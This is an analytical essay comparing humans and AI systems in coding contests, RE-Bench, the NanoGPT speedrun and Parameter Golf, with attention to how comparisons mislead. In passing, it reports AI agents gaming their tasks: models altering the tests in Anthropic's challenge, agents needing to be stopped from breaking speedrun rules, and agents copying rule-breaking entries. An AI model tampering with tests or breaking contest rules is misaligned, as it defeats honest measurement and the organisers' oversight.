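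Paid studies can't easily match the reach of a public challenge. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a substantial study of its kind, compared AI agents with 61 experts under controlled time budgets. If one engineer in 500 can beat a model, a random group of 61 engineers would include such a person only about 11% of the time, and a group of 500 about 63% of the time. Careful recruitment improves those odds only if the researchers know where to look, and they probably wouldn't have recruited the blogger who reached 1,474 cycles with almost no relevant experience.

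A developer could use an open challenge to find strong entrants, then pay them to attempt a new task for a fixed number of hours, with and without a model. It shouldn't expect the same person to come first again. Gwern points out that unless two tests correlate perfectly, the chance that one person comes top in both shrinks towards 1/*n* as the group grows. The winner would still be well worth testing. If scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.7, the best of 1,000 people on the first would on average score about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on the second, better than roughly 99% of the group.

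## Contests and experiments that give people and models the same time

In a live programming contest, the organisers write a new problem, release it to everyone at the same moment and rank the submissions received by the deadline. Nobody has seen a solution beforehand, and the results include contestants who do badly, whereas failed attempts at an open challenge usually go unrecorded. AI developers have entered several of these contests since 2025. In July 2025 a person narrowly beat the strongest model entered, but a year later some of the best programmers in the world lost heavily to AI.

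### A narrow human win in 2025

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests with a worldwide ranking. Its heuristic contests set problems that nobody could solve perfectly in the time allowed, so contestants keep improving a program until the deadline, much as people do on Anthropic's task. Each year AtCoder invites the top-ranked contestants to a final in Tokyo. In 2025 it added an exhibition match, "Humans vs AI", against a system from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. There was no parallel contest for the public, according to *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025).

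On 16 July, AtCoder gave the finalists ten hours to work on a single problem. They had to move each robot across a grid to its own destination, using as few commands as possible. They could add walls before the robots set off and move robots in groups, but robots could block each other.

Contestants in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* could resubmit as often as every five minutes. The ranking during the contest was provisional. AtCoder computed the final ranking by running each contestant's last working submission on new inputs, so a program tuned to the earlier inputs would have lost its advantage.

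Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known online as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points. OpenAI's system came second with about 1.65 trillion, so he finished roughly 9.5% ahead. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that everyone worked on identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. This hardware can hardly have included the computers that ran the model, which were presumably OpenAI's own.

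The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help for the full ten hours and led for most of them. Dębiak overtook it near the end. He had decided that he couldn't design the groups, the routes and the walls all at once in ten hours, so he put the robots in one group, sent it along a fixed route and let his program search for better wall positions. At the end, the program moved any stragglers one by one. He prefers simple methods because he can test and change them quickly and loses less time if an idea is wrong, according to the newspaper profile *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026).

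Dębiak beat the model, and newspapers reported a human victory. The model finished ahead of every other finalist (ten according to heise online, eleven according to the newsletter Understanding AI). The contest was one run of one model on one problem, and if the two had been evenly matched, Dębiak would still have won half the time. He warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest.

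### How the contests turned

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has entered its system ALE-Agent in AtCoder's regular online contests by special arrangement. ALE-Agent came 21st out of more than 1,000 in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December it won a four-hour contest against 804 people, which Sakana AI calls the first known win by an AI agent in a major contest of this kind.

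The December problem was about machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on up several levels. A program had to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order. The organisers expected good entrants to compare many rough plans first, then improve the best ones with simulated annealing, a search that makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. At the improvement stage, ALE-Agent also removed and rebuilt large parts of a plan, which let it change strategy late in the search. The human runner-up, yosupo, made large changes too, although the agent took this approach further.

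One contest is too little evidence for Sakana AI's claim that the win proves AI can make original scientific discoveries. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it and was stunned by the result. After reading the agent's logs, he thought people were still better at reasoning out the rough plan, and that the agent's advantage came from trying an enormous number of variations. The agent had entered many contests before it won one. Sakana AI's rating for it across all of them would put it 66th among active users, which is a better guide to its usual strength than the win.

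The next world final, in July 2026, had two parts, and the heuristic part now ran over two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* offered an extra 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to anyone who came first and beat OpenAI's system. Contestants had to produce 100 different levels of brightness on a 20-by-20 stage by placing mirrors, beam splitters and absorbers in a light's path. They could change parts only 200 times in total, so they needed a layout that could produce many levels with few changes.

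The organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A person briefly took the lead on the second day. But OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best person's score, the Korean journalist 안 reported in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. That ratio depends on how AtCoder converts brightness errors into points, so it doesn't mean the program was seven times as good, and it can't be compared with the 9.5% of the year before. Dębiak's estimate is easier to interpret. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

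The algorithm part took place the next day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems with exact answers, worth 8,300 points in total. OpenAI's system solved all five in the seven hours. The runner-up, a Belarusian programmer known as tourist, scored 4,300 points. Given the value of each problem, he must have solved A, B and D. No human contestant solved C or E.

This match also shows why fresh problems matter. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system had typically solved everything in earlier contests within an hour. In Tokyo it took about three hours to solve D, and nearly six hours and five wrong submissions to solve E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes him as saying that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had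 seen. The earlier results therefore overstated how fast the system would be on new problems, though part of the difference is that these problems were harder.

At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the best of 139 university teams solved 11 of 12 problems, and OpenAI's systems solved all 12. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in August 2026, a contest for school students, the top human score was 498.27 out of 600. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 on the same problems, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions. According to the paper, this was the first time an AI system outscored the best human contestant at an IOI. The system was built specifically for the contest, whereas OpenAI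 says it didn't train its systems for particular competitions.

| Contest | People | Time limit | Best human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | Invited finalists | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points | 1.65 trillion points |
| ICPC final, September 2025 | 139 university teams | 5 hours | 11 problems | 12 problems (OpenAI) |
| AtCoder regular contest, December 2025 | 804 open entrants | 4 hours | Second place | First place (Sakana AI) |
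| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | 12 finalists | Two days | About a seventh of the AI's score | Near the maximum (OpenAI) |
| AtCoder algorithm final, July 2026 | 12 finalists | 7 hours | 4,300 points | 8,300 points (OpenAI) |
| IOI, August 2026 | School students | Two 5-hour sessions | 498.27 points | 535.4 points (Nemotron) |

Developers choose which contests to enter and which results to announce, so this list probably makes AI systems look a little more reliable than they are. But AtCoder ran and scored four of the six contests and announced both of its 2026 matches in advance, so its contests provide much stronger evidence than a developer's own test.

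### What a shared deadline leaves unequal

A person and a model given the same amount of time can do very different amounts of work. In its four-hour win, ALE-Agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times. That is about 20 calls a minute, and no person can examine ideas that fast. The whole run cost about $1,300. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the cost of its runs in Tokyo, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its win took a thousand dollars of computation or a million.

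People also get tired. Dębiak said after the 2025 final that he had competed in several events over three days and slept about ten hours in total. In 2026, AtCoder accepted no submissions between ten at night and eight in the morning, which let people sleep without watching the ranking. But unless AtCoder also made OpenAI stop its system, the model could have kept working all night.

People and models also differ in the tools they can use. AtCoder's rules for its regular heuristic contests forbid people to use an AI agent that automatically runs a program, checks the result and improves the program. ALE-Agent works this way. The December contest therefore compared an agent with people who weren't allowed to use one, and didn't test how well an expert with the same agent would have done.

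AtCoder has found this distinction hard to maintain. Its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat assistants now run such loops after a standard prompt, so a contestant could break the rule unintentionally. AtCoder plans to ban generative AI from its short contests, except for code completion.

ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a web service, allowed any use of AI in 2026. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), one of the problem-writers, worried that it could become a contest over who spends the most on coding agents. Many people who had practised on old problems reported that agents quickly beat the original winning scores. So the organisers spread the service over several continents, with slow connections between them, and put some of the necessary clues in server logs and stored data, where an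 agent reading only the code would miss them. They also left out a classic fault, in which a program sends the database a separate query for every item in a list, partly because agents now fix it instantly.

### What 7,257 games against OpenAI Five concealed

Before he competed against OpenAI's model, Dębiak helped build OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions, and a few days later OpenAI let the public play against it for four days in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. The event was closer to an open challenge than to an AtCoder final, because anyone could play and teams could return as often as they liked. But OpenAI recorded every game, including the ones people lost.

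Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of the games, losing 42 to 29 different teams.

That average suggests that a team had about a 0.6% chance of winning each game. The 29 teams that won at least once had 13 further wins between them. If every team had the same 0.6% chance, those further wins would have taken about 2,200 more games, or 77 per team. A game takes around 45 minutes, so each team would have had to play for nearly 60 hours in four days. It is far more likely that a few teams had a much better chance than the rest.

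The totals don't show why. Some of those teams may have been exceptionally strong, or they may have found a weakness that worked repeatedly. The 99.4% figure is the right measure of how a typical team would do, but it is misleading about whether a determined opponent can beat the system reliably. For that question, the results of individual teams over repeated games matter much more.

### RE-Bench and the crossing point

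A contest shows who was ahead at the deadline. To find out how the result depends on the deadline, researchers have to measure people and models at several points in time. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench (Wijk et al.), using models that are now old.

RE-Bench has seven tasks in AI research engineering. In one, the person or agent writes a fast kernel for a graphics chip. In another, they repair a partly scrambled language model. In a third, they run small training experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger run. Each task comes with a working but poor solution that scores 0. The researchers' own strong solution scores 1, and higher scores are possible.

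METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong reference solution in 24%. These figures matter as much as the comparison with AI because they show that the tasks were possible in eight hours but hard even for experts.

The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but improved much less than people did when they had more time.

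Let *H*(*t*) be the expected human score after *t* hours and *M*(*t*) the model's. The crossing point is the time *t*\* at which

*H*(*t*\*) = *M*(*t*\*).

On RE-Bench it lay somewhere between two and eight hours, probably closer to eight, since the experts' lead was small by then.

A simple example shows what can move this point. Suppose people spend an hour reading and then gain 0.1 points an hour, while a model gets most of its gains early and levels off at 0.5:

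*H*(*t*) = 0.1(*t* − 1) for *t* above 1, and *M*(*t*) = 0.5(1 − e^(−*t*)).

The curves cross after almost exactly six hours. Making the model ten times as fast, while it still levels off at 0.5, moves the crossing by less than a minute. Raising that level to 1.0 at the original speed moves the crossing to 11 hours. Speed therefore helps a model win short contests but does little for it in long ones, where it has to keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone.

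The four-to-one result at two hours needs some caution. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and people who have spent most of the two hours reading have had little time to improve it. When one score is close to zero, the ratio between the two scores can be huge even if the gap is modest.

The 32-hour human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, compared with agents' runs that also total 32 hours. No expert worked for 32 hours. The best of four normally distributed scores is expected to be about one standard deviation above the average, so pooling attempts raises the human score a lot if experts' scores differ widely. The right-hand end of the human curve therefore reflects how much experts vary, and someone who spent four eight-hour days on one task might score higher or lower.

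### Whether the crossing has moved

The AtCoder heuristic finals suggest that people now need much more time to overtake a model. In 2025 the model led for most of the ten-hour contest, and the best person passed it shortly before the end. In 2026 the best person was far behind the model after two days. If Dębiak's guess is right, people would have needed several more days to catch up.

But he was guessing how long people would take to match a score that was already near the maximum. People could eventually match it, but they had no room to beat it clearly. If higher scores had been possible, a person might have overtaken the model on the fifth day, or the model might have kept improving.

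The shorter contests fit the same pattern. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, says ALE-Agent had already placed highly before its win, especially in short contests. Sakana AI says it still has to improve on tasks that last several days or more. On Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.5 tied with the best candidate at two hours, while people reportedly stayed ahead without a time limit. The later Claude Fable 5 beat every mainly human score on the public record in four hours.

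These results can't be joined into one curve. RE-Bench averaged over experts, while the AtCoder finals compare a model with whoever was best on the day, and a model falls behind the best person sooner than it falls behind the average one. The tasks also give feedback at different speeds. An AtCoder program gets a score within minutes, but a researcher who trains a model may have to wait hours to learn whether an idea worked, and an agent can't shorten that wait by thinking faster. It would be surprising if today's models still fell behind at eight hours on RE-Bench, but the date when people could no longer overtake a model within two days in Tokyo doesn't show when the change happened on RE-Bench.

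Most of the later benchmarks that METR looked at can't show where human and model scores cross as time increases, because they have a human baseline at only one length of time or none at all. Finding a crossing requires human scores at two or more lengths of time, and preferably a record of each person's score throughout the attempt, which takes little extra effort to collect once somebody is already doing the task.

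### Two scores for one model on the same day

A model's curve also depends on its harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day in September 2026, and very little of the gap came from a difference in effort settings.

The right score to compare with people's results depends on the purpose of the comparison. A person playing the games remembers earlier moves and the reasons for them. The standard harness cuts off long histories, so it arguably gives the model a handicap that no human tester had. But ARC Prize also wants to compare models from different companies, and using features that one company built for its own models would make that unfair. The standard score suits that purpose, while the higher score is closer to what the system can do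 when its makers set it up.

The Nemotron results also show how much a harness can raise a model's score. Ginsburg reports that after special training the smaller Nemotron model scored 291 points on the 2025 IOI problems, well below the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. With GenCorrect, a harness that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions, it scored 468, comfortably above the gold threshold.

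ARC Prize's best-known figure for human performance is that people can solve 100% of the environments, its term for the games. Untrained people between them finished every game, but the figure doesn't mean that any one person finished them all.

The share of games that at least one person finishes can be much higher than the share an average person finishes. Suppose ten people try each game and each has a 30% chance of finishing it. The chance that at least one of them finishes is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so nearly every game would count as solvable by people even though the average person fails seven times out of ten. Comparing a model's 62.7% with "humans: 100%" therefore compares one player's score with the combined successes of a group. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for an average tester is on the same scale as the model's score, though OpenAI has a stake in the result.

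### What a human baseline has to report

In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is better than people. Their checklist covers how researchers choose, recruit and pay participants, what instructions, tools and time participants get, and how researchers analyse the results.

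The choice of human competitors can change both the outcome and what "better than humans" means. AtCoder's finalists came from the top of a world ranking, IOI contestants are still at school, and ARC Prize recruited members of the public without regard to skill. A model that beats the best IOI contestant would not necessarily beat the best adult programmer.

Pay affects how hard people try. In the 2025 AtCoder final, the winner received 500,000 yen (about 2,900 euros) and only the top three won anything, so a contestant in eighth place late in the day had little financial reason to continue. This matters a good deal for a claim about the average finalist, though little for one about the best person. A paid study can offer everyone a fee and a bonus that rises with their score.

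Developers often don't report which tools a model had until somebody asks. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, couldn't at first find out whether the systems at the 2025 ICPC final could run the code they wrote. Ten days later he added that Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI had confirmed that the models could compile and test their solutions but had no internet access. Running code makes it much easier to catch mistakes before submitting, so a reader who didn't know about it would have misjudged what the models could do by reasoning alone.

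Contests handle the number of attempts worst. OpenAI used several models at the ICPC. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The contest records those submissions, but not how many candidate solutions the system wrote and discarded before each one. People also discard ideas, but far fewer. A useful report would give the number of parallel runs, the total computation and the rule for choosing what to submit. Sakana AI published most of this information by reporting its model calls and cost.

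AtCoder's finals and RE-Bench make it possible to report how many people tried, how the median person did and how much the scores varied, which are unknown in an open challenge. RE-Bench results can also show whether a model is better than most experts or only better than experts who have just started the task.

A group of twelve AtCoder finalists or 61 RE-Bench recruits will probably not include the rare outsider whom an open call can find. The longest AtCoder final lasted two days and each RE-Bench attempt eight hours, so neither tests the claim that the best people beat Claude when given unlimited time. Both also need tasks that a computer can score immediately, which excludes most engineering work that takes weeks.

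None of these designs compared an expert using a model with the same model alone. AtCoder may come close to doing so. On 30 July 2026 it announced that it was considering two divisions for its long contests, one for people only and one for people with AI. If both divisions got the same problem and AtCoder also ran an agent by itself, comparing the three sets of results would give a rough idea of what people and AI each contribute. The estimate would be rough because contestants would choose their own division, and the best programmers might all prefer the same one.

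## Public leaderboards where each record builds on the last

On a cumulative leaderboard, entrants start with the best solution so far. They copy it, change something and submit the result, which becomes the new record if it scores better. By contrast, contestants in an AtCoder final start with an empty file, and people who try Anthropic's challenge start with a slow program and a number to beat.

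The chain of records shows roughly how much each idea was worth. In a contest to make a program faster, where the record falls from *t*₀ to *t*ₙ over *n* steps, the total speed-up is

*t*₀/*t*ₙ = (*t*₀/*t*₁) × (*t*₁/*t*₂) × … × (*t*ₙ₋₁/*t*ₙ),

and each factor is one record's contribution. But that contribution depends on what the solution already contained, and a later change can make it worthless. In an experiment that Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes, the model Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new one had made them useless. A list of records would still count both as progress.

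### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a large modern one. Every entrant trains it on web text with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the clock stops when its prediction error on text outside its training data falls to 3.28. Entrants can change the model's design, the code that runs on the chips, and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.

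Identical chips rarely run at exactly the same speed, so entrants time both the old record and their new version on their own machines. The maintainer then subtracts the difference between the two times from the official record. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the entrant's machines the old version took 86.74 seconds and the new one took 86.22. The official record therefore fell by 0.52 seconds, to 85.58.

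METR's April 2026 analysis covers the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, rated how deep each idea was and traced where it came from.

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or software library | A faster attention library | 6.7 times |
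| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A connection pattern from image models | 3.0 times |
| Invented | Core idea first appeared in the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6 times |

The three speed-ups multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. METR also classified the ideas as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speed-up, leaving only about 1.5-fold for the rest. One record cut the time substantially just by switching to a newly released library.

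These totals favour early changes. The first 20 records mostly brought the training code up to the standard of published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. Since January 2025 a third of the records have been inventions, but most of the easy savings had already been made by then. Training time also doesn't measure how useful an idea is elsewhere. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger models, adopted Muon.

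According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Many of the ideas behind the drop had appeared only in the speedrun's own code.

### The four records credited partly to AI agents

Four of the 77 records name an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were research systems built by specialist teams, not ordinary coding assistants. Hiverge improved the way training runs across several chips, Locus and Aster sped up individual kernels, and Station changed the training schedule. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

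METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four randomly chosen recent human records could easily look the same. The figures in its analysis support this. If a third of recent human records are inventions, four random ones will include no invention about 20% of the time (0.67^4). That chance falls below 5% only with eight or more records.

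METR also didn't know how much computation the agents had used, how many of their attempts had failed, or how closely people had directed them. A team that asked its agent to speed up one kernel would get a shallow record even if the agent could do more.

### What the list of records leaves out

METR names contamination as one of four limits on what the speedrun can show about agents, since the records and much of the research behind them are public. METR later saw this when it started agents from a record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and proposed a technique from a later record. Starting from the newest record prevents such copying, but the agent may still know published research that nobody has tried in the speedrun yet. People borrow from papers too, so this knowledge matters mainly when testing whether agents can invent things.

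The list also omits ideas that failed. One contributor told METR that about 20 of the 25 hours behind a record were spent on exploration, most of it unsuccessful. Another record took roughly three days and about 30 ideas. An agent that failed hundreds of times for each success would look the same on the list as one that succeeded on its first attempt.

The speedrun also trains a very small model. A trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with 100 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that some entrants exploit quirks of the benchmark. Muon shows that an idea can carry over to larger models, but it is one success among 77 records.

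The speedrun covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody knows how much faster AI research as a whole would become if agents sped up this stage.

### What agents have done since

By the end of April 2026, the speedrun had 82 records from 38 contributors. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's automated research system had cut the training time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a reduction of less than 3%. The company measured the result itself, but it released material from the runs for others to inspect.

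Agents have made larger gains on a newer speedrun track that counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change only the optimiser and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, which develops tools for automated research, ran Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 for two weeks. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990.

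The agents needed a good deal of help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times during the agents' roughly 10,000 training runs, mostly to check on progress but also to restart agents or stop them breaking the rules. Claude's best solution relied on Contra-Muon, an optimiser that a human entrant had already published. Claude found it only because a restart made it look at the public entries again. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

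Humans soon retook the lead, with a claimed record of 2,600 steps by August. Prime Intellect then ran a larger experiment with 18 models, which had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the claimed human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

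Small differences in that ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day. Fable 5's lead is much bigger. Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. They reran experiments with borderline results before rejecting an idea, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the solution had changed. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether that was a limit of the models or a result of the task, which may reward careful tuning more than new ideas.

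### Pricing a 1% improvement in human work

Researchers can use a long history of records to estimate how much human work a given amount of progress takes. METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated 142 hours of work for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with human estimates, so METR raised its figures by 58%. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The model's estimates for individual records were unreliable. It estimated about seven hours for one that took its contributor 40, most of them spent reading and experimenting.

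Even the corrected figure may be much too low. METR didn't count about 500 more hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported for direct work.

Each further 1% improvement took about the same amount of work as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR had expected the work to increase as the easy improvements ran out. If the amount stays the same, an agent that takes 1% off the current record has done what would take a person at least two days. A single reference score, such as Anthropic's 1487 cycles, can't be used to convert a better result into hours of work in this way.

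### Starting agents from a chosen record

METR used its estimate to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. This is like the crossing point on RE-Bench, but in dollars instead of hours. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's percentage improvement after spending *x* dollars, and people achieve 1% for every $2,500, the horizon *x*\* is the point where

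*A*(*x*\*) = *x*\*/2,500.

Below that budget the agent is better value, and above it the person is.

In its July 2026 study, METR started six models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and gave each up to $10,000 for model calls and chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains came from lucky runs and disappeared when METR timed the solutions again. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Their horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively.

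The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. The horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120 if a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The 1.5% speed-up doesn't depend on that estimate, so it is the more reliable result. METR describes it as equivalent to one or two human contributions, achieved after five days and thousands of dollars.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, but rejected tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. Freezing saves time in reaching this particular target but would help little in training other models.

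METR's agents probably had a harder task than Prime Intellect's. Prime Intellect's agents started from a weak baseline, while METR's started near the record, after people had already found most of the obvious improvements. An agent also helped set Record 72, so agents may already have used up some of the improvements they find most easily. METR didn't test Fable 5, which did far better than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's experiment, so the July results may well understate what the newest models can do from the same starting point.

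### Parameter Golf

In March 2026, OpenAI launched Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best possible language model in at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The model and its training code together had to fit into 16 MB. Entries were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Better predictions reduce the number of bits needed, so lower scores are better.

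OpenAI supplied a simple model that scored 1.2244 as a starting point and asked people to improve on it. Unlike Anthropic's open challenge, the contest gave people no way to win by beating an AI system's best result on the same task.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks. The documentation on Mintlify gives dates of 18 March to 30 April, just over six weeks, so OpenAI may be including the time it took to review the last entries. A second track accepted experimental entries that didn't meet the ten-minute limit, and half the entries on its leaderboard still beat the baseline.

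Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) calculate in *Parameter Golf* that the best verified score fell 13.6%, to 1.058. About 0.10 of the improvement came in the first six days. The next month added less than 0.06, and the last eight days added 0.006.

Some of the early progress came from changing how the models were scored. The baseline's scoring code cut the text into separate blocks, so the model had to predict the start of each block with almost no context. Entrants changed the code to show the model more of the preceding text, which improved the score by 0.032 without any change to the model. That was about a fifth of the improvement in the whole contest, so a reader who saw only the first and last scores would overestimate how much the models had improved.

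### How coding agents changed the contest

The vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. According to OpenAI, agents made it easier to set up experiments, understand unfamiliar code and try speculative ideas that would once have taken too long. The cloud company Runpod also helped so many people take part by providing $1 million of computing.

Many Parameter Golf entries were small variations on the current leaders. This spread good ideas quickly, and other entrants refined them, but it also made original work harder to find among the near-copies. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on the invalid method. Because the entries were public, one mistake could spoil many of them, whereas models that altered the tests in Anthropic's challenge spoiled only their own users' entries.

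OpenAI's staff couldn't read every submission, because hundreds sometimes arrived in a day. During the contest they built a tool based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that monitored new entries and flagged some for human review. OpenAI doesn't give the tool's error rate. Participants built their own tools to check whether entries followed the rules, and one participant ran a regular news bulletin about the contest with a coding agent's help.

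OpenAI itself reproduced the results of every entry on the record leaderboard, so the records are trustworthy, but they are a small part of the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found scores for 1,478 entries, and only 61 of them were verified records. They excluded another 48 because the scores were so low that the models had probably seen the test text. Entrants reported nearly all the other scores themselves.

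### Which ideas deserve the credit

Paudel and Sheshappanavar used the large number of entries to look for techniques that worked. For each technique, they compared the average score of the entries that used it with the average of those that didn't. Entries with GPTQ, a method for storing a model's parameters in less space, were better by 0.155 bits per byte on average.

That comparison is misleading, because strong late entries used GPTQ along with many other improvements, while the entries without it included most of the weak early ones. When the researchers looked only at the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, the apparent benefit of GPTQ disappeared, as did that of most other techniques. This doesn't prove that the techniques were useless, since nearly every strong entry used some of them and few comparable entries went without. To find out, somebody would have to train the same model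 with and without each technique.

The clearest exception was n-gram backoff, an old method that predicts text from counts of short sequences. Among the 429 strong entries, those that used it scored 0.080 better on average, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that it helps even a competitive model. But much of this advantage must come from scores that OpenAI never confirmed. Every entry in the group scored below 1.10, so the n-gram entries averaged less than 1.02, while the best verified score was 1.058. Some of the unconfirmed entries may have used an invalid method that agents had copied from one another.

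The order of the leaderboard also doesn't reliably show who built on whose work. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* gives the example of entry 1530, which scored better than entry 1514 but wasn't built on it. The author of entry 1530 started from entry 1523 and added work from two others. Dividing one record by the next, as in the formula for the speedrun, would credit entry 1530 with the difference between two separate lines of work.

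### Why the records don't separate people from models

Nearly every entrant in Parameter Golf worked with an agent, so the results can't show whether people or models are better at the task. The human records in the speedrun aren't purely human either. METR counted a record as an agent's only if the official history credited an agent, so someone who got an ordinary coding assistant to do half the work would count as a human contributor.

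Joint credit also doesn't show where the ideas came from. A person may have supplied the central idea and left the agent to tune it, or may only have started the agent. Even an agent that works alone can draw on other people's ideas. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a group of agents working on Parameter Golf, which tell them to search the web for help with difficult design questions and to consult a library of other entries.

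Judging whether an agent did well requires knowing how much its computation cost. Suppose two agents each improve the speedrun record by 1%, one for $500 and the other for $50,000. By METR's estimate, the first would cost a fifth as much as a person and the second 20 times as much, but the leaderboard would list them as equals. In practice, spending can differ widely. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent between $3,000 and $4,000 on chips for all their records combined. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips in two weeks, which would cost $28,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

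Organisers could ask entrants to report their computing costs, their failed runs and what they told the agent to do. Prime Intellect published its run logs and the agents' notes, so outsiders can tell that Contra-Muon came from a person. But such records don't show what the person would have achieved without the agent. METR would ideally compare people with and without AI help on the speedrun, but says this is difficult to organise.

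## What developers gain and lose by publishing a test

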